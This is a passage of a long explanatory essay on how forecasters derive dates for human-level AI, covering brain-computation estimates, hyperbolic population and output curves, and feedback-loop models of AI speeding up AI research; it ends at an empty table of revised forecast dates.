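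The later date also requires very fast growth. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ calculations per second for the same $1,000 takes 30 doublings, and Kurzweil allows about 14 years for them, or less than six months each. If computing per dollar doubled every year, it would reach his threshold in the early 2060s. If it doubled every two years, as the FAQ has it, it would get there in the early 2090s.

AI Impacts also points out some smaller gaps. Kurzweil compares all living brains with the machines produced in one year, when he should compare them with all the machines in use. That makes little difference if computers last only a few years. He also argues that machines have advantages such as accuracy and the ability to run constantly at full capacity, but having some advantages doesn't make a machine better overall.

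Kurzweil expects a machine to pass the Turing test in 2029. He bases this date on the same hardware curve and on a claim that the software will be ready at about the same time.

### From running a brain to training one

All of these calculations estimate the computing power needed to run a mind. But a computer as fast as a brain still needs to be programmed or trained, and training a modern AI system takes far more computing than producing a single answer. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast when a developer would be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

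Cotra based several estimates of the required computing on biology. The lowest was roughly what a brain performs while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was roughly what all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed, about 10⁴¹. She then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how much more developers would spend, and how much less computing better algorithms would need. She weighted the biological estimates and combined them into a forecast with a median date of 2050.

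Her two extremes differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, or about 56 doublings. With the FAQ's two-year doubling time, choosing one over the other would move the date by more than a century. The median therefore depended heavily on the weights, which were matters of judgement. In 2022, two years after her earlier estimate, Cotra moved her median ten years earlier, to about 2040. No new measurement of the brain prompted the change, which she made partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough.

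Others used the same approach with a single requirement. According to AI Impacts, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2021 that 10²⁹ operations would probably be enough to train transformative AI, and that someone would probably carry out a training run that large by 2040. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* lets users choose their own assumptions about the computing required, algorithmic progress, investment and the price of hardware. The FAQ's estimate had only the computing required and the price of hardware as explicit inputs. It used a fixed budget of one engineer and left out algorithms.

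### Does software follow hardware?

Over thirty years of work on computer vision, Moravec found that robots' abilities rose with the power of the computers that researchers could use. A machine running a million instructions per second could follow a white line on a mottled background, ten million were enough to follow complex grey patches, and a hundred million let a vehicle follow a road. On this view, programmers need machines fast enough to try things on, rather than a great discovery for each advance.

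His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, disagreed. He thought the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Moravec's premise that software follows hardware has a better record when judged by the computers on researchers' desks than by the fastest supercomputers. The fastest supercomputer passed his estimate for the brain in 2005, and the long wait afterward seems to support McCarthy. But Moravec had remarked in 2004 that robotics researchers had no access to such machines, so the wait should be counted from a later date if software follows the hardware they can use at their desks. By 2020 one person could buy a graphics card with about a third of the computing power that Moravec attributed to the brain, and AI has improved very quickly since then. This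 does not settle how long software lags behind hardware.

In a 2011 article in *MIT Technology Review*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued against Kurzweil's date of 2045, making the best-known case against assuming that the software would be ready by the predicted date. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, he thought human-level software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch.

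He did not expect brain science to advance fast enough, because scientists had barely begun to understand how the brain produces thought. He also argued that progress in understanding a natural system tends to slow as it goes deeper, since each advance uncovers more complexity and requires more specialised knowledge. He called this the complexity brake. As for building a mind from scratch, the AI programs of 2011 worked only within narrow limits.

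In his book, Kurzweil had argued that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially. The resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling every year, and researchers quickly turned new data into working models. These are measures of data, and Allen argued that more data need not bring proportionally more understanding. AI Impacts adds that Kurzweil never converted progress in software into years, so he had shown that the progress was fast but not that it would be fast enough.

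Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain is less complicated than Allen made it look. The genome that guides its growth holds a modest amount of information, so much of the brain's structure must consist of repeated patterns. He also cited a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988 but took about one minute in 2003. The speed-up was about 43 million times, with faster processors accounting for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

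Allen and Kurzweil both expected the decisive work to come from neuroscience, but it did not. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that borrow only loosely from the brain. Developers train them on huge amounts of text and then on tasks with feedback. This is Allen's third route, building from scratch, which he had thought unpromising. He was right that brain science would not supply the software quickly. Kurzweil's example of the planning problem has held up better than his argument about brain scans, because algorithms have kept improving very fast.

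In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, credited algorithms with more of the recent gains than computing power. He was responding, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), to OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on AI development. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Outsiders had assumed that training took far more.

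Kurzweil estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so by his estimate a brain performs about 10²⁵ calculations in its first thirty years. Leading AI developers already use roughly that much computation to train a model.

Kaplan's figures also show how much a model can gain after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. The successive models Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text about equally well at the end of that stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives feedback. Reinforcement learning also uses computing power, so the scores alone don't show how much of the gain came from better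 methods and how much from more hardware.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) offers an outside estimate, using a statistical model that puts many tests on one scale and compares the results with the computing used for training. According to Epoch AI's summary, developers need about six times less computing each year to reach the same capability. That is equivalent to computing power doubling every four and a half months, compared with every two years for hardware in the FAQ. Six years of these efficiency gains would cover the FAQ's whole 50,000-fold gap, and four years would more than cover the gap between 10²⁶ operations and Kokotajlo's 10²⁹.

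Gains like these undermine predictions based on when hardware will reach a fixed target. If algorithms keep improving, the computing needed falls every year and the date comes forward. The estimate doesn't provide a new date, however, because it measures how much computing developers need to repeat what AI can already do. The amount needed for an ability that no system yet has is still unknown.

Progress in algorithms may depend on hardware, because researchers discover faster algorithms by running experiments. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model in which spending on computing also drives algorithmic progress, so that growth in the length of task AI can complete is proportional to growth in computing. If computing grows half as fast after 2030, task length also grows half as fast, and a forecast that assumed steady progress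 would give too early a date. Under this model, hardware can still determine the rate of progress even if Kaplan is right about where recent gains came from.

The model assumes that software improvements alone cannot cause runaway progress, so it cannot serve as evidence against that possibility. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that progress could speed up even if training runs do not get much larger, as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports that he still called computing an important foundation for AI research. If McCandlish is right, human-level AI could arrive well before the dates projected from hardware growth. If progress still depends on larger experiments, the supply of chips and electricity over the next few years matters more to a date like 2035 than any estimate of the brain's computing power.

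## How can a growth curve point to a single year?

A hyperbolic curve becomes infinite in a particular year, called its pole, which can be calculated from the curve's formula. A projection of computer prices gives a year only when combined with a separate target, such as the computing power of a brain. In the best-known example of a hyperbolic projection, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated in *Doomsday* that if the human population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

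### The doomsday equation

How fast a population grows depends on its size, *N*, and its growth per head, *a*, which is births minus deaths per person per year. So d*N*/d*t* = *aN*, and if *a* is constant, the growth is exponential. Biologists usually assume that *a* falls as *N* rises, because crowded animals compete for food. For example, a population of fruit flies in a milk bottle grows for a while and then levels off.

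Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed the opposite for people. People can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might be better at overcoming hazards and feeding itself. They let growth per head rise with population:

*a* = *a*₀*N*^(1/*k*)

Putting this into the first equation gives d*N*/d*t* = *a*₀*N*^(1 + 1/*k*). Dividing both sides by *N*^(1 + 1/*k*) and integrating shows that *N*^(−1/*k*) falls in a straight line over time. It must therefore reach zero at some date *t*₀, and at that date *N* is infinite:

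*N* = *K*/(*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*

The three researchers found 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ almost to 1960, and chose the constants that gave the smallest squared errors. They got *K* = 1.79 × 10¹¹, *k* = 0.990 and *t*₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The estimates were typically about 7 percent off the curve. Because *k* is so close to 1, each doubling takes about half the time left before *t*₀. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next doubling was due in about 33.

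The decimal .87 falls in mid-November. Von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, and Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls the choice of day a joke. The stated margin of error runs from 2021 to 2032.

The formula gives these populations:

| Year | Formula | Real population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4.0 billion |
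| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion |
| 2023 | 47 billion | 8.1 billion |

For about three decades, the world's population was higher than the formula predicted. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall, who looked back at the forecast in *Science* in October 2026, notes that demographers' projections in the 1960s and 1970s repeatedly underestimated growth and that the formula was more accurate. In 1987 Umpleby published an article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population dropped below the curve in the mid-1990s. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* puts the crossing at about 1993, but Willms' *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* has the population still ahead in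 1994.

After that, the formula and the actual population diverged quickly. The formula gives about 60 trillion people one day before the date when it goes to infinity. A month before that date, Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) put the actual population at around 8.3 billion.

### Why the population left the curve

The formula would have failed even if nobody had changed their behaviour. It sets the yearly growth rate at *k* divided by the years remaining, which is 1.5 percent in 1960, 3.7 percent in 2000 and 14 percent in 2020. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) says that a population cannot more than double every generation, however much food it has. If a generation is 25 years, the formula exceeded that limit in about 1977. The limit is a little too strict, since couples with eight surviving children would quadruple the population,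 but the formula exceeded even that rate in about 1994.

Population growth actually slowed because contraception became easier to get, more women went to school and took jobs, and people moved to cities. The growth rate had peaked at about 2.3 percent in 1963, by IBTimes UK's figures. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster had described the growth correctly just as his description stopped being true.

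In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer derived nearly the same curve from three assumptions, which Sandberg sets out. A larger population contains more inventors, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. Better technology raises output. The population then grows until output per person is back at subsistence level. Together, these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, so *k* is 1 and the curve has a pole.

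The third assumption failed during the 20th century, when couples began having fewer children than they could afford to feed. Technology kept improving and output kept rising, but people no longer used the extra output to raise more children.

Von Foerster and his colleagues wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. They expected it to be extraordinarily difficult to set up. The global birth rate is now less than half what it was in 1960, without any such worldwide mechanism.

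Birchenall's explanation is more general. According to Nautilus, he thinks the mathematics was sound but that von Foerster mistook temporary demographic conditions for permanent ones. Someone who extrapolated Neolithic trends in 200 BCE would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

Yakovenko's fits support him. From 10,000 BCE to about 1700, the population follows a slow curve with a pole in 3130. Around 1700, roughly when the Industrial Revolution began, growth switched to a much faster curve with a pole in 2030. This casts doubt on the 1960 paper's claim that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years and Elizabeth I to within 110. On Yakovenko's figures, anyone who extrapolated from the trend before 1700 would have predicted a date about 1,100 years too late.

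### How the same curve gives 2035

Eder's 1993 argument for a Singularity in 2035 also used a hyperbolic curve of human population, alongside a projection of computer hardware. His date is eight years later than von Foerster's, and very small differences in the calculation can produce a gap of that size.

If *k* is exactly 1, then 1/*N* falls in a straight line, and two points are enough to find the pole, where the line reaches zero. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, list the years in which the population passed each billion. If it took *T* years to go from *n* billion to *n* + 1 billion, the pole lies *n* × *T* years after the second date. The table applies this method to successive milestones, with Yakovenko's figure for 2023 added, and to two longer stretches.

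| First point | Second point | Year of the pole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 1804 | 2 billion, 1927 | 2050 |
| 2 billion, 1927 | 3 billion, 1960 | 2026 |
| 3 billion, 1960 | 4 billion, 1974 | 2016 |
| 4 billion, 1974 | 5 billion, 1987 | 2039 |
| 5 billion, 1987 | 6 billion, 1999 | 2059 |
| 6 billion, 1999 | 8.06 billion, 2023 | 2093 |
| 1 billion, 1804 | 5 billion, 1987 | 2033 |
| 2 billion, 1927 | 6 billion, 1999 | 2035 |

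A line drawn in 1993 through the whole period since 1804 would have given 2033, so Eder's date was a fair reading of the long-run trend. But from the 1970s onwards, each new billion people moved the pole further into the future, which is a sign that growth was no longer hyperbolic.

To get from a pole in the number of people to a prediction about machines, someone also has to argue that growth really depends on the total amount of thinking that gets done, and that machines will take over the thinking when the population stops growing. That may be right, but then the date should come from a forecast about machines.

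### From people to output

Johansen and Sornette looked for a common pole in several series: world population and world output since year 0, the Dow Jones share index since 1790 (extrapolated before 1896), the S&P index since 1871, and some regional share indices since 1920. All had grown faster than exponentially.

The year was much harder to find than the acceleration. When Johansen and Sornette fitted the pole and the exponent together, many combinations worked almost equally well, because a later pole with a steeper exponent looks much like an earlier pole with a gentler one. So they fixed the year in advance and checked the fit. For population, curves with poles at 2030, 2040 and 2050 all matched the acceleration. When they left the year free in a slightly extended formula, they got 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones and 2067 for the S&P.

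To narrow this down, they added oscillations that speed up as the pole approaches, and arrived at 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and the economy. They had physical reasons for adding the oscillations, which occur near some singularities in nature, but they acknowledged that an extra degree of freedom is bound to improve a fit.

The agreement between population and output is less impressive than it looks, because for most of the 2,000 years the output figures were partly computed from population. The economist J. Bradford DeLong, who produced the output figures, had no direct records of income for most of history. For dates before 1820, he estimated income per person from the population's growth rate, as Roodman (2020) explains in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*.

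Robin Hanson fitted a different kind of curve to similar data. He modelled world output over two million years as the sum of three exponentials, one each for hunting, farming and industry. In this model, all three were growing from the start, but the faster ones began so small that they took longer to show. None of them reaches infinity at a finite date. Hanson based his prediction on how much growth sped up between eras. Output doubled about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time from 6.3 years to between nine and sixteen days. Hanson tentatively suggested that such an era might begin within the next century.

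His caution was appropriate, because two jumps are very little evidence about the size of a third and even less about its date. Roodman notes that a pole would appear only if the jumps continued and each era were shorter than the last.

Roodman, who worked at Open Philanthropy, built the most careful of these models. He wanted to test a comfortable expectation that many economists share, that world growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less during this century. His data run from 10,000 BCE, when he puts world output at $1.6 billion a year, to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. In simplified form, his equation is:

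growth rate = *sY*^*B* + *δ* + a random shock

Here *Y* is world output, *s* reflects how much of it people reinvest, and *δ* is the rate at which productive capacity wears out. The random shocks allow for historical accidents, such as a plague that could delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years and push back every later date with it. The important number is *B*, because growth tends to be hyperbolic if *B* is above zero.

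Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the reinvestment part of the growth rate by about 46 percent. Starting from 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a standard error of eight years. The chance that this never happens is about 1 in 10⁶⁹ in the model. That figure is so small because the model's shocks are too weak to stop the explosion, and it doesn't include the far larger chance that the model is wrong.

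He reran the model on other data:

| Data | Median year |
|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BCE (preferred) | 2047 |
| The same, with early output revised down | 2050 |
| The same, with early output revised up | 2043 |
| World output since 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| World output since 1 million BCE, figures every ten years after 1950 | 2041 |
| World output since 10,000 BCE, stopping in 2000 | 2031 |
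| DeLong's series since 10,000 BCE, stopping in 2000 | 2022 |
| World population since 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

Little is known about the economy of 5000 BCE, but errors in the ancient figures hardly affect the projected date. Recent figures affect it a great deal. The projected explosion was 31 years away with data up to 2000, and still 28 years away with data up to 2019.

Roodman found the same weakness when he compared each observation with the model's prediction for it. Growth in the 19th century and up to 1913 was faster than predicted, and since 1960 it has fallen further and further below the predictions. The fit is even worse for output per person, which explodes by 6600 BCE in a typical simulated history.

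Roodman's reply to the economists is still partly persuasive. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, and the standard models reproduce such steady growth only because economists assume that some input grows at a constant rate. If every input depends on output, steady growth almost never occurs. So two centuries of steady growth in rich countries may be a temporary pause in acceleration, though the model cannot predict when it would end.

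### Choosing the events and the measure

Some curves use lists of historic turning points instead of population or output. Roodman cites a 1947 list by the writer François Meyer as perhaps the first such attempt. It has upswings in 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 and 1750, with gaps of 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years. If the gaps kept shrinking in the same proportion as the last two, they would reach zero in about 2172. Adding the electronic computer in 1945, which plenty of people would include, changes the result to 2029, more than 140 years earlier.

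Lists like this also tend to point to the present, because people know much more about recent inventions than ancient ones and divide recent history more finely. Suppose a historian picks one turning point from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years. If the gaps keep shrinking tenfold, the turning points converge on the year the historian makes the list, so a historian who used the same method in 1500 would have found a singularity in 1500.

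The year can also depend entirely on which measure is used. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking piece with a countdown clock, Pedersen (February 2026) fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress: scores on MMLU (a broad exam for language models), the amount of text a dollar buys, the time between major releases, the share of code that AI writes, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour, meaning abilities that models show unexpectedly.

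Pedersen first looked for the single pole that best fitted all five measures. The best year was always the last one in the search range, however far the range extended, because a hyperbola with a very distant pole is almost a straight line, and straight lines fitted the data well. So Pedersen checked each measure separately for a year where the fit was best and beyond which it got worse. Only the count of papers on emergence had such a year, with a pole on a Tuesday in 2034.

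Soon afterwards a reader found three wrong MMLU scores. Pedersen corrected them, reran the calculation and got the same date to the millisecond, because the exam scores had no influence on it. The share of code had no influence either, because it had only two data points, and a hyperbola with two adjustable constants can pass through any two points exactly.

Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them grows towards infinity. The claim about excitement fairly describes the fit, but the claim about machines does not follow. Exam scores and shares of code cannot exceed 100 percent, so neither could have had a real pole, however fast the machines were improving. Pedersen also took the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar before fitting it. A straight line on a logarithmic scale is exponential growth, so this measure was doubling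 at regular intervals, which is not what people usually mean by a constant rate of improvement.

The choice of formula matters too. Roodman describes a model by the economist Ronald Lee in which population and technology speed each other up, much as in Kremer's model. Lee's equation has a slightly different form, and growth in his model can accelerate forever without reaching a pole. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman grants that the hyperbola and the sum of exponentials are arguably both "outside views", forecasts that rely on the broad historical pattern and set aside the details of the present case. So a forecaster can't choose between the two just by preferring outside views.

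### A change of regime instead of an infinity

Johansen and Sornette argue that a singularity in a model marks "an important transition or change of regime", just as equations for a material give infinite values near the point where it changes state. On this view, von Foerster was right, because humanity did go through one of the largest demographic changes in its history.

But the change came much too early for the date to have been useful, since the growth rate peaked in the 1960s, six decades before the pole. Johansen and Sornette have a similar gap between their peak in 1970 and their pole in about 2052. They answer that 80 years is only about 4 percent of the 2,000 years in their data, and that real transitions are never perfectly sharp. By that standard, an error of nearly 500 years would be acceptable for Roodman's date of 2047, which draws on 12,000 years of data.

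The pole also could not be used to predict how growth would change. A reader of the 1960 paper who expected a change of regime might have guessed famine, war or settlement in space, but probably not that people would choose smaller families. Roodman shows how open the question is by adding natural resources to a simulated economy. When growth uses up resources faster than they recover, output shoots up as before and then falls to zero. Sandberg describes a model by Rein Taagepera in which population growth also starts out hyperbolic. The population can then exhaust its resources and stop growing, or keep growing at an accelerating rate without ever reaching a pole.

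If a boom, a collapse and a levelling-off all count as the predicted transition, the prediction cannot fail, because it rules out only that the quantity follows the curve all the way to infinity, which nobody thought possible.

Yakovenko takes a bigger risk by making a testable forecast of what will happen instead. He modifies the hyperbola so that the population peaks near the pole, at 8.23 billion in 2030, and falls to about 5.8 billion by 2062. That requires an average decline of about 1.1 percent a year, while even Japan's population is shrinking by only 0.77 percent. The UN expects growth to continue until the mid-2080s and to peak at about 10.3 billion. Popular Science's figure of 8.3 billion is already above Yakovenko's maximum, although he uses World Bank data, which run slightly lower than the UN's. His forecast will probably prove wrong within a few years.

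The part of this work that holds up best is Kremer's loop, in which more minds produce more technology and more technology supports more minds. The loop stopped working when people no longer responded to higher output by having more children. AI could restart it, because a company can spend revenue on more computers and run more artificial researchers on them. Roodman also considers AI the most plausible cause of a new acceleration. The timing would then depend on when machines can do the work of inventors, which can't be determined from records of ancient populations or output.

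## How are dates derived from the progress of current AI?

To predict when machines will do the work of inventors, forecasters now usually measure something AI systems can do, extrapolate it to the level where AI could take over AI research, and estimate how much faster progress would be after that. Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky both worked out the idea of this speed-up before these measurements were made, when no AI could yet do a researcher's job.

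### Solomonoff's growing research community

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) set out a series of milestones. The bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take from 1 to 50 years. A machine with roughly human ability in fields such as mathematics and science would follow some years later. He then asked how fast computer science would advance if people kept buying such machines and put them to work on it.

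Let *C* be the size of the research community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. *R* is the yearly spending on artificial researchers, scaled so that *R* = 1 buys the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price. Then:

*C*′ = *Rx*

*x*′ = *ACx*

The community grows by whatever the money buys, and the price of computing falls at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. With human researchers alone, the community's size, *C*, is 1. Solomonoff assumed that the price would then halve every four years, so the constant of proportionality, *A*, is ln 2 / 4, or about 0.173 per year.

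The top equation says that *x* = *C*′/*R*. Putting this into the right-hand side of the other gives *x*′ = (*A*/*R*)*CC*′, and integrating from the start gives *x* = 1 + *A*(*C*² − 1)/(2*R*). Since *C*′ = *Rx*, it follows that:

*C*′ = *A*(*C*² − 1)/2 + *R*

Growth depends on the square of *C*, so the curve is hyperbolic and has a pole for any positive *R*. The waiting time is the integral of 1/*C*′ as *C* runs from 1 to infinity:

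*T* = (2/*A*) × arctan(*b*)/*b*, where *b* = √(2*R*/*A* − 1)

When *R* is below about 0.087, the number under the root is negative, and the formula becomes (2/*A*) × artanh(*a*)/*a*, where *a* = √(1 − 2*R*/*A*).

| *R* | Solomonoff's figure | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

Solomonoff's figures are slightly too long, though not by enough to matter. Cutting the budget a hundredfold lengthens the wait less than fivefold, because most of the growth comes from the feedback loop rather than the money. Most of the growth also comes very late. With *R* = 0.1, the community takes 5.3 years to double and almost ten years to grow tenfold, and it reaches a hundred times its original size only six weeks before the pole, where its predicted size becomes infinite. Solomonoff thought infinity "a bit high"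 but expected hundredfold growth within the 11 years.

He also attached dates to the calculation. In 1985 he guessed that hardware to match one brain cost $10 million, so 10,000 machines, his rough figure for the size of the computer science community, would cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, they would cost $100 million after forty years, so the calculation starts in 2025. Spending $10 million a year makes *R* equal to 0.1, which puts the pole in 2036. This is one of the few calculations from the 1980s that gives a date within a year of 2035, although his wide range for the theory of problem solving could have moved it by decades.

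Yudkowsky's 1996 model, which has no budget, is based on how quickly computing speed doubles. In the passage that Papworth quotes, it doubles every two years of work. Once AIs do the work, those are two years of the AIs' subjective time, which take less calendar time as computers get faster. The first doubling after human equivalence takes two calendar years, the next takes one, then six months, and the series ends after four years. Yudkowsky used the computer speeds of the time and an estimate of the brain's processing power, and wrote that the numbers "match in: 2021". People usually read that as the year of the Singularity. It could also be the year in which computers match the brain, which would put the end of the series in 2025.

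Both men used hardware prices to date the start of the loop. Yudkowsky later rejected this method. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argues that the arrival of AGI depends on three factors combined, that only computing power can be read off a graph, and that not knowing even one of the three makes the date unreliable. Measuring what AI systems can do avoids part of this objection, since a measured ability reflects better algorithms as well as better chips.

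### Task time horizons

The measure forecasters use most is the task time horizon, which the Berkeley nonprofit METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and security to attempt more than a hundred tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It gives each agent six independent runs at each task, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The 50 percent horizon is the human completion time at which that predicted chance is one half. It measures the difficulty of tasks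 by how long they take people, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster.

GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Opus 4.6.

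Others have noticed the same acceleration. *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth at about tenfold a year since 2024, up from roughly threefold before, and predicts a return to the slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Epoch AI compared four measures of ability and found that progress had sped up on three. In the best fit, "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, followed a separate trend two to three times as steep.

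To turn a horizon into a date, a forecaster picks a target and counts doublings:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

The last model METR had measured by May 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, introduced in April, with a time horizon of roughly 16 hours. Suppose that AI could take over research once it can do tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 125 times the current horizon, or 7.0 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, AI would get there in 28 months, in August 2028.

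| Target | Doublings from 16 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | August 2028 | May 2030 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | February 2029 | April 2031 |
| A forty-year career (80,000 hours) | 12.3 | May 2030 | June 2033 |

All of these dates fall before 2035. Even with a whole career as the target, the horizon's growth would have to slow to about one doubling every nine months to push the date back to 2035.

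The starting point is less certain than it looks in the table. METR's 95 percent range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a span of 3.7 doublings, which would take 15 months at the faster rate. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR (2026) had already noted in January that the set contained few tasks the newest models failed.

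A bigger problem is choosing the target, because nobody knows which time horizon would let a company do without its engineers, and possibly no finite horizon would. People also disagree about the shape of the curve. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, but some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the last, in which case long horizons would be reached much sooner.

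Forecasters can also extrapolate revenue. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from the leading AI companies' revenue of about $20 billion. If that kept growing 4.1-fold a year, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Before then, either revenue growth would have to slow or the economy would have to grow much faster. *AI Futures Model* gives this method some weight but prefers to extrapolate abilities, because revenue trends change often and no particular amount of revenue corresponds to AGI.

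### What AI can do at the end of 2026

AI systems can now finish many programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have helped settle mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Researchers at the companies that build these systems use them in their daily work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic employees with access to its strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People still direct the research, although METR saw signs that AI would soon make more contributions of its own.

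AI's abilities remain uneven. In March 2026, METR reported that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests. OpenAI still aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. Altman said in October 2025 that the company might fail completely to meet that goal, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*.

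### How much AI speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has built the most detailed public models of the speed-up. It uses three milestones:

- Automated Coder: a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding;
- Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI;
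- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI is better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, which sets a higher bar than human-level AI.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved away from time horizons as their main guide to when the Automated Coder would arrive. They preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolated the excess over 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives May 2028.

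The least reliable input is today's uplift. An experiment by METR put it between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported about 4 in an April survey. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for resting part of a safety argument on such a survey, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. With the rest of Kokotajlo's numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

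Faster programming speeds up research as a whole by a smaller factor, because programming is only part of the work. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes 1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*s*) times faster. If coding is half the work, making it twelve times faster makes research only 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only double its speed. For a larger speedup, AI has to take over the other half too, above all the choice of which experiments to run, which the AI Futures Project calls research taste.

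In the group's model, AI automates coding first, then research taste. Each gain makes algorithms improve faster, which brings the next gain sooner. This is Solomonoff's loop with limits on chips and experiments included. In August the group added a delay, because a better algorithm doesn't help until the company has trained a new AI with it. This change made very fast explosions less likely in the model.

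### How the authors' dates moved

*AI 2027*, the scenario that made the group well known, came out in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding in early 2027, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. The authors have revised their own dates repeatedly since.

| When stated | Whose date | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
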